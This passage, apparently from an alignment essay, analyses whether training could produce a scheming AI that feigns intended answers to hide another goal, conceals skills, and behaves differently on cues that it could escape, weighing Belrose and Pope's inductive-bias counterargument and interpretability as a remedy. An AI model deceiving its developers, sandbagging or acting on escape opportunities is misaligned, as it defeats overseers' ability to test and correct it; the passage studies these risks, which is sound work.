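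Scheming could break the parity between goals and capabilities, independently of any counting argument. A system that understood its training and already had some other aim might give the intended answers on purpose. Almost any goal would then fit almost any set of training examples, and examples designed to expose a wrong goal would fail because the system would recognize what its developers wanted. A system could also hide a skill, but it can't reliably solve hard problems by pretending to have a skill it lacks.

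Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such systems. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a claim about inductive bias, and the poisoned networks show that a bias can keep training away from nearby solutions. Their argument may be weaker for agents that reason at length before acting, because a small cue can change a long chain of reasoning.

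If such a system existed, its behaviour would reveal its skills far better than its goals. The difference would then be one of kind for behavioural evidence from that system. Developers could still examine its internal workings, or try to shape its goals earlier in training, before it could deceive them.
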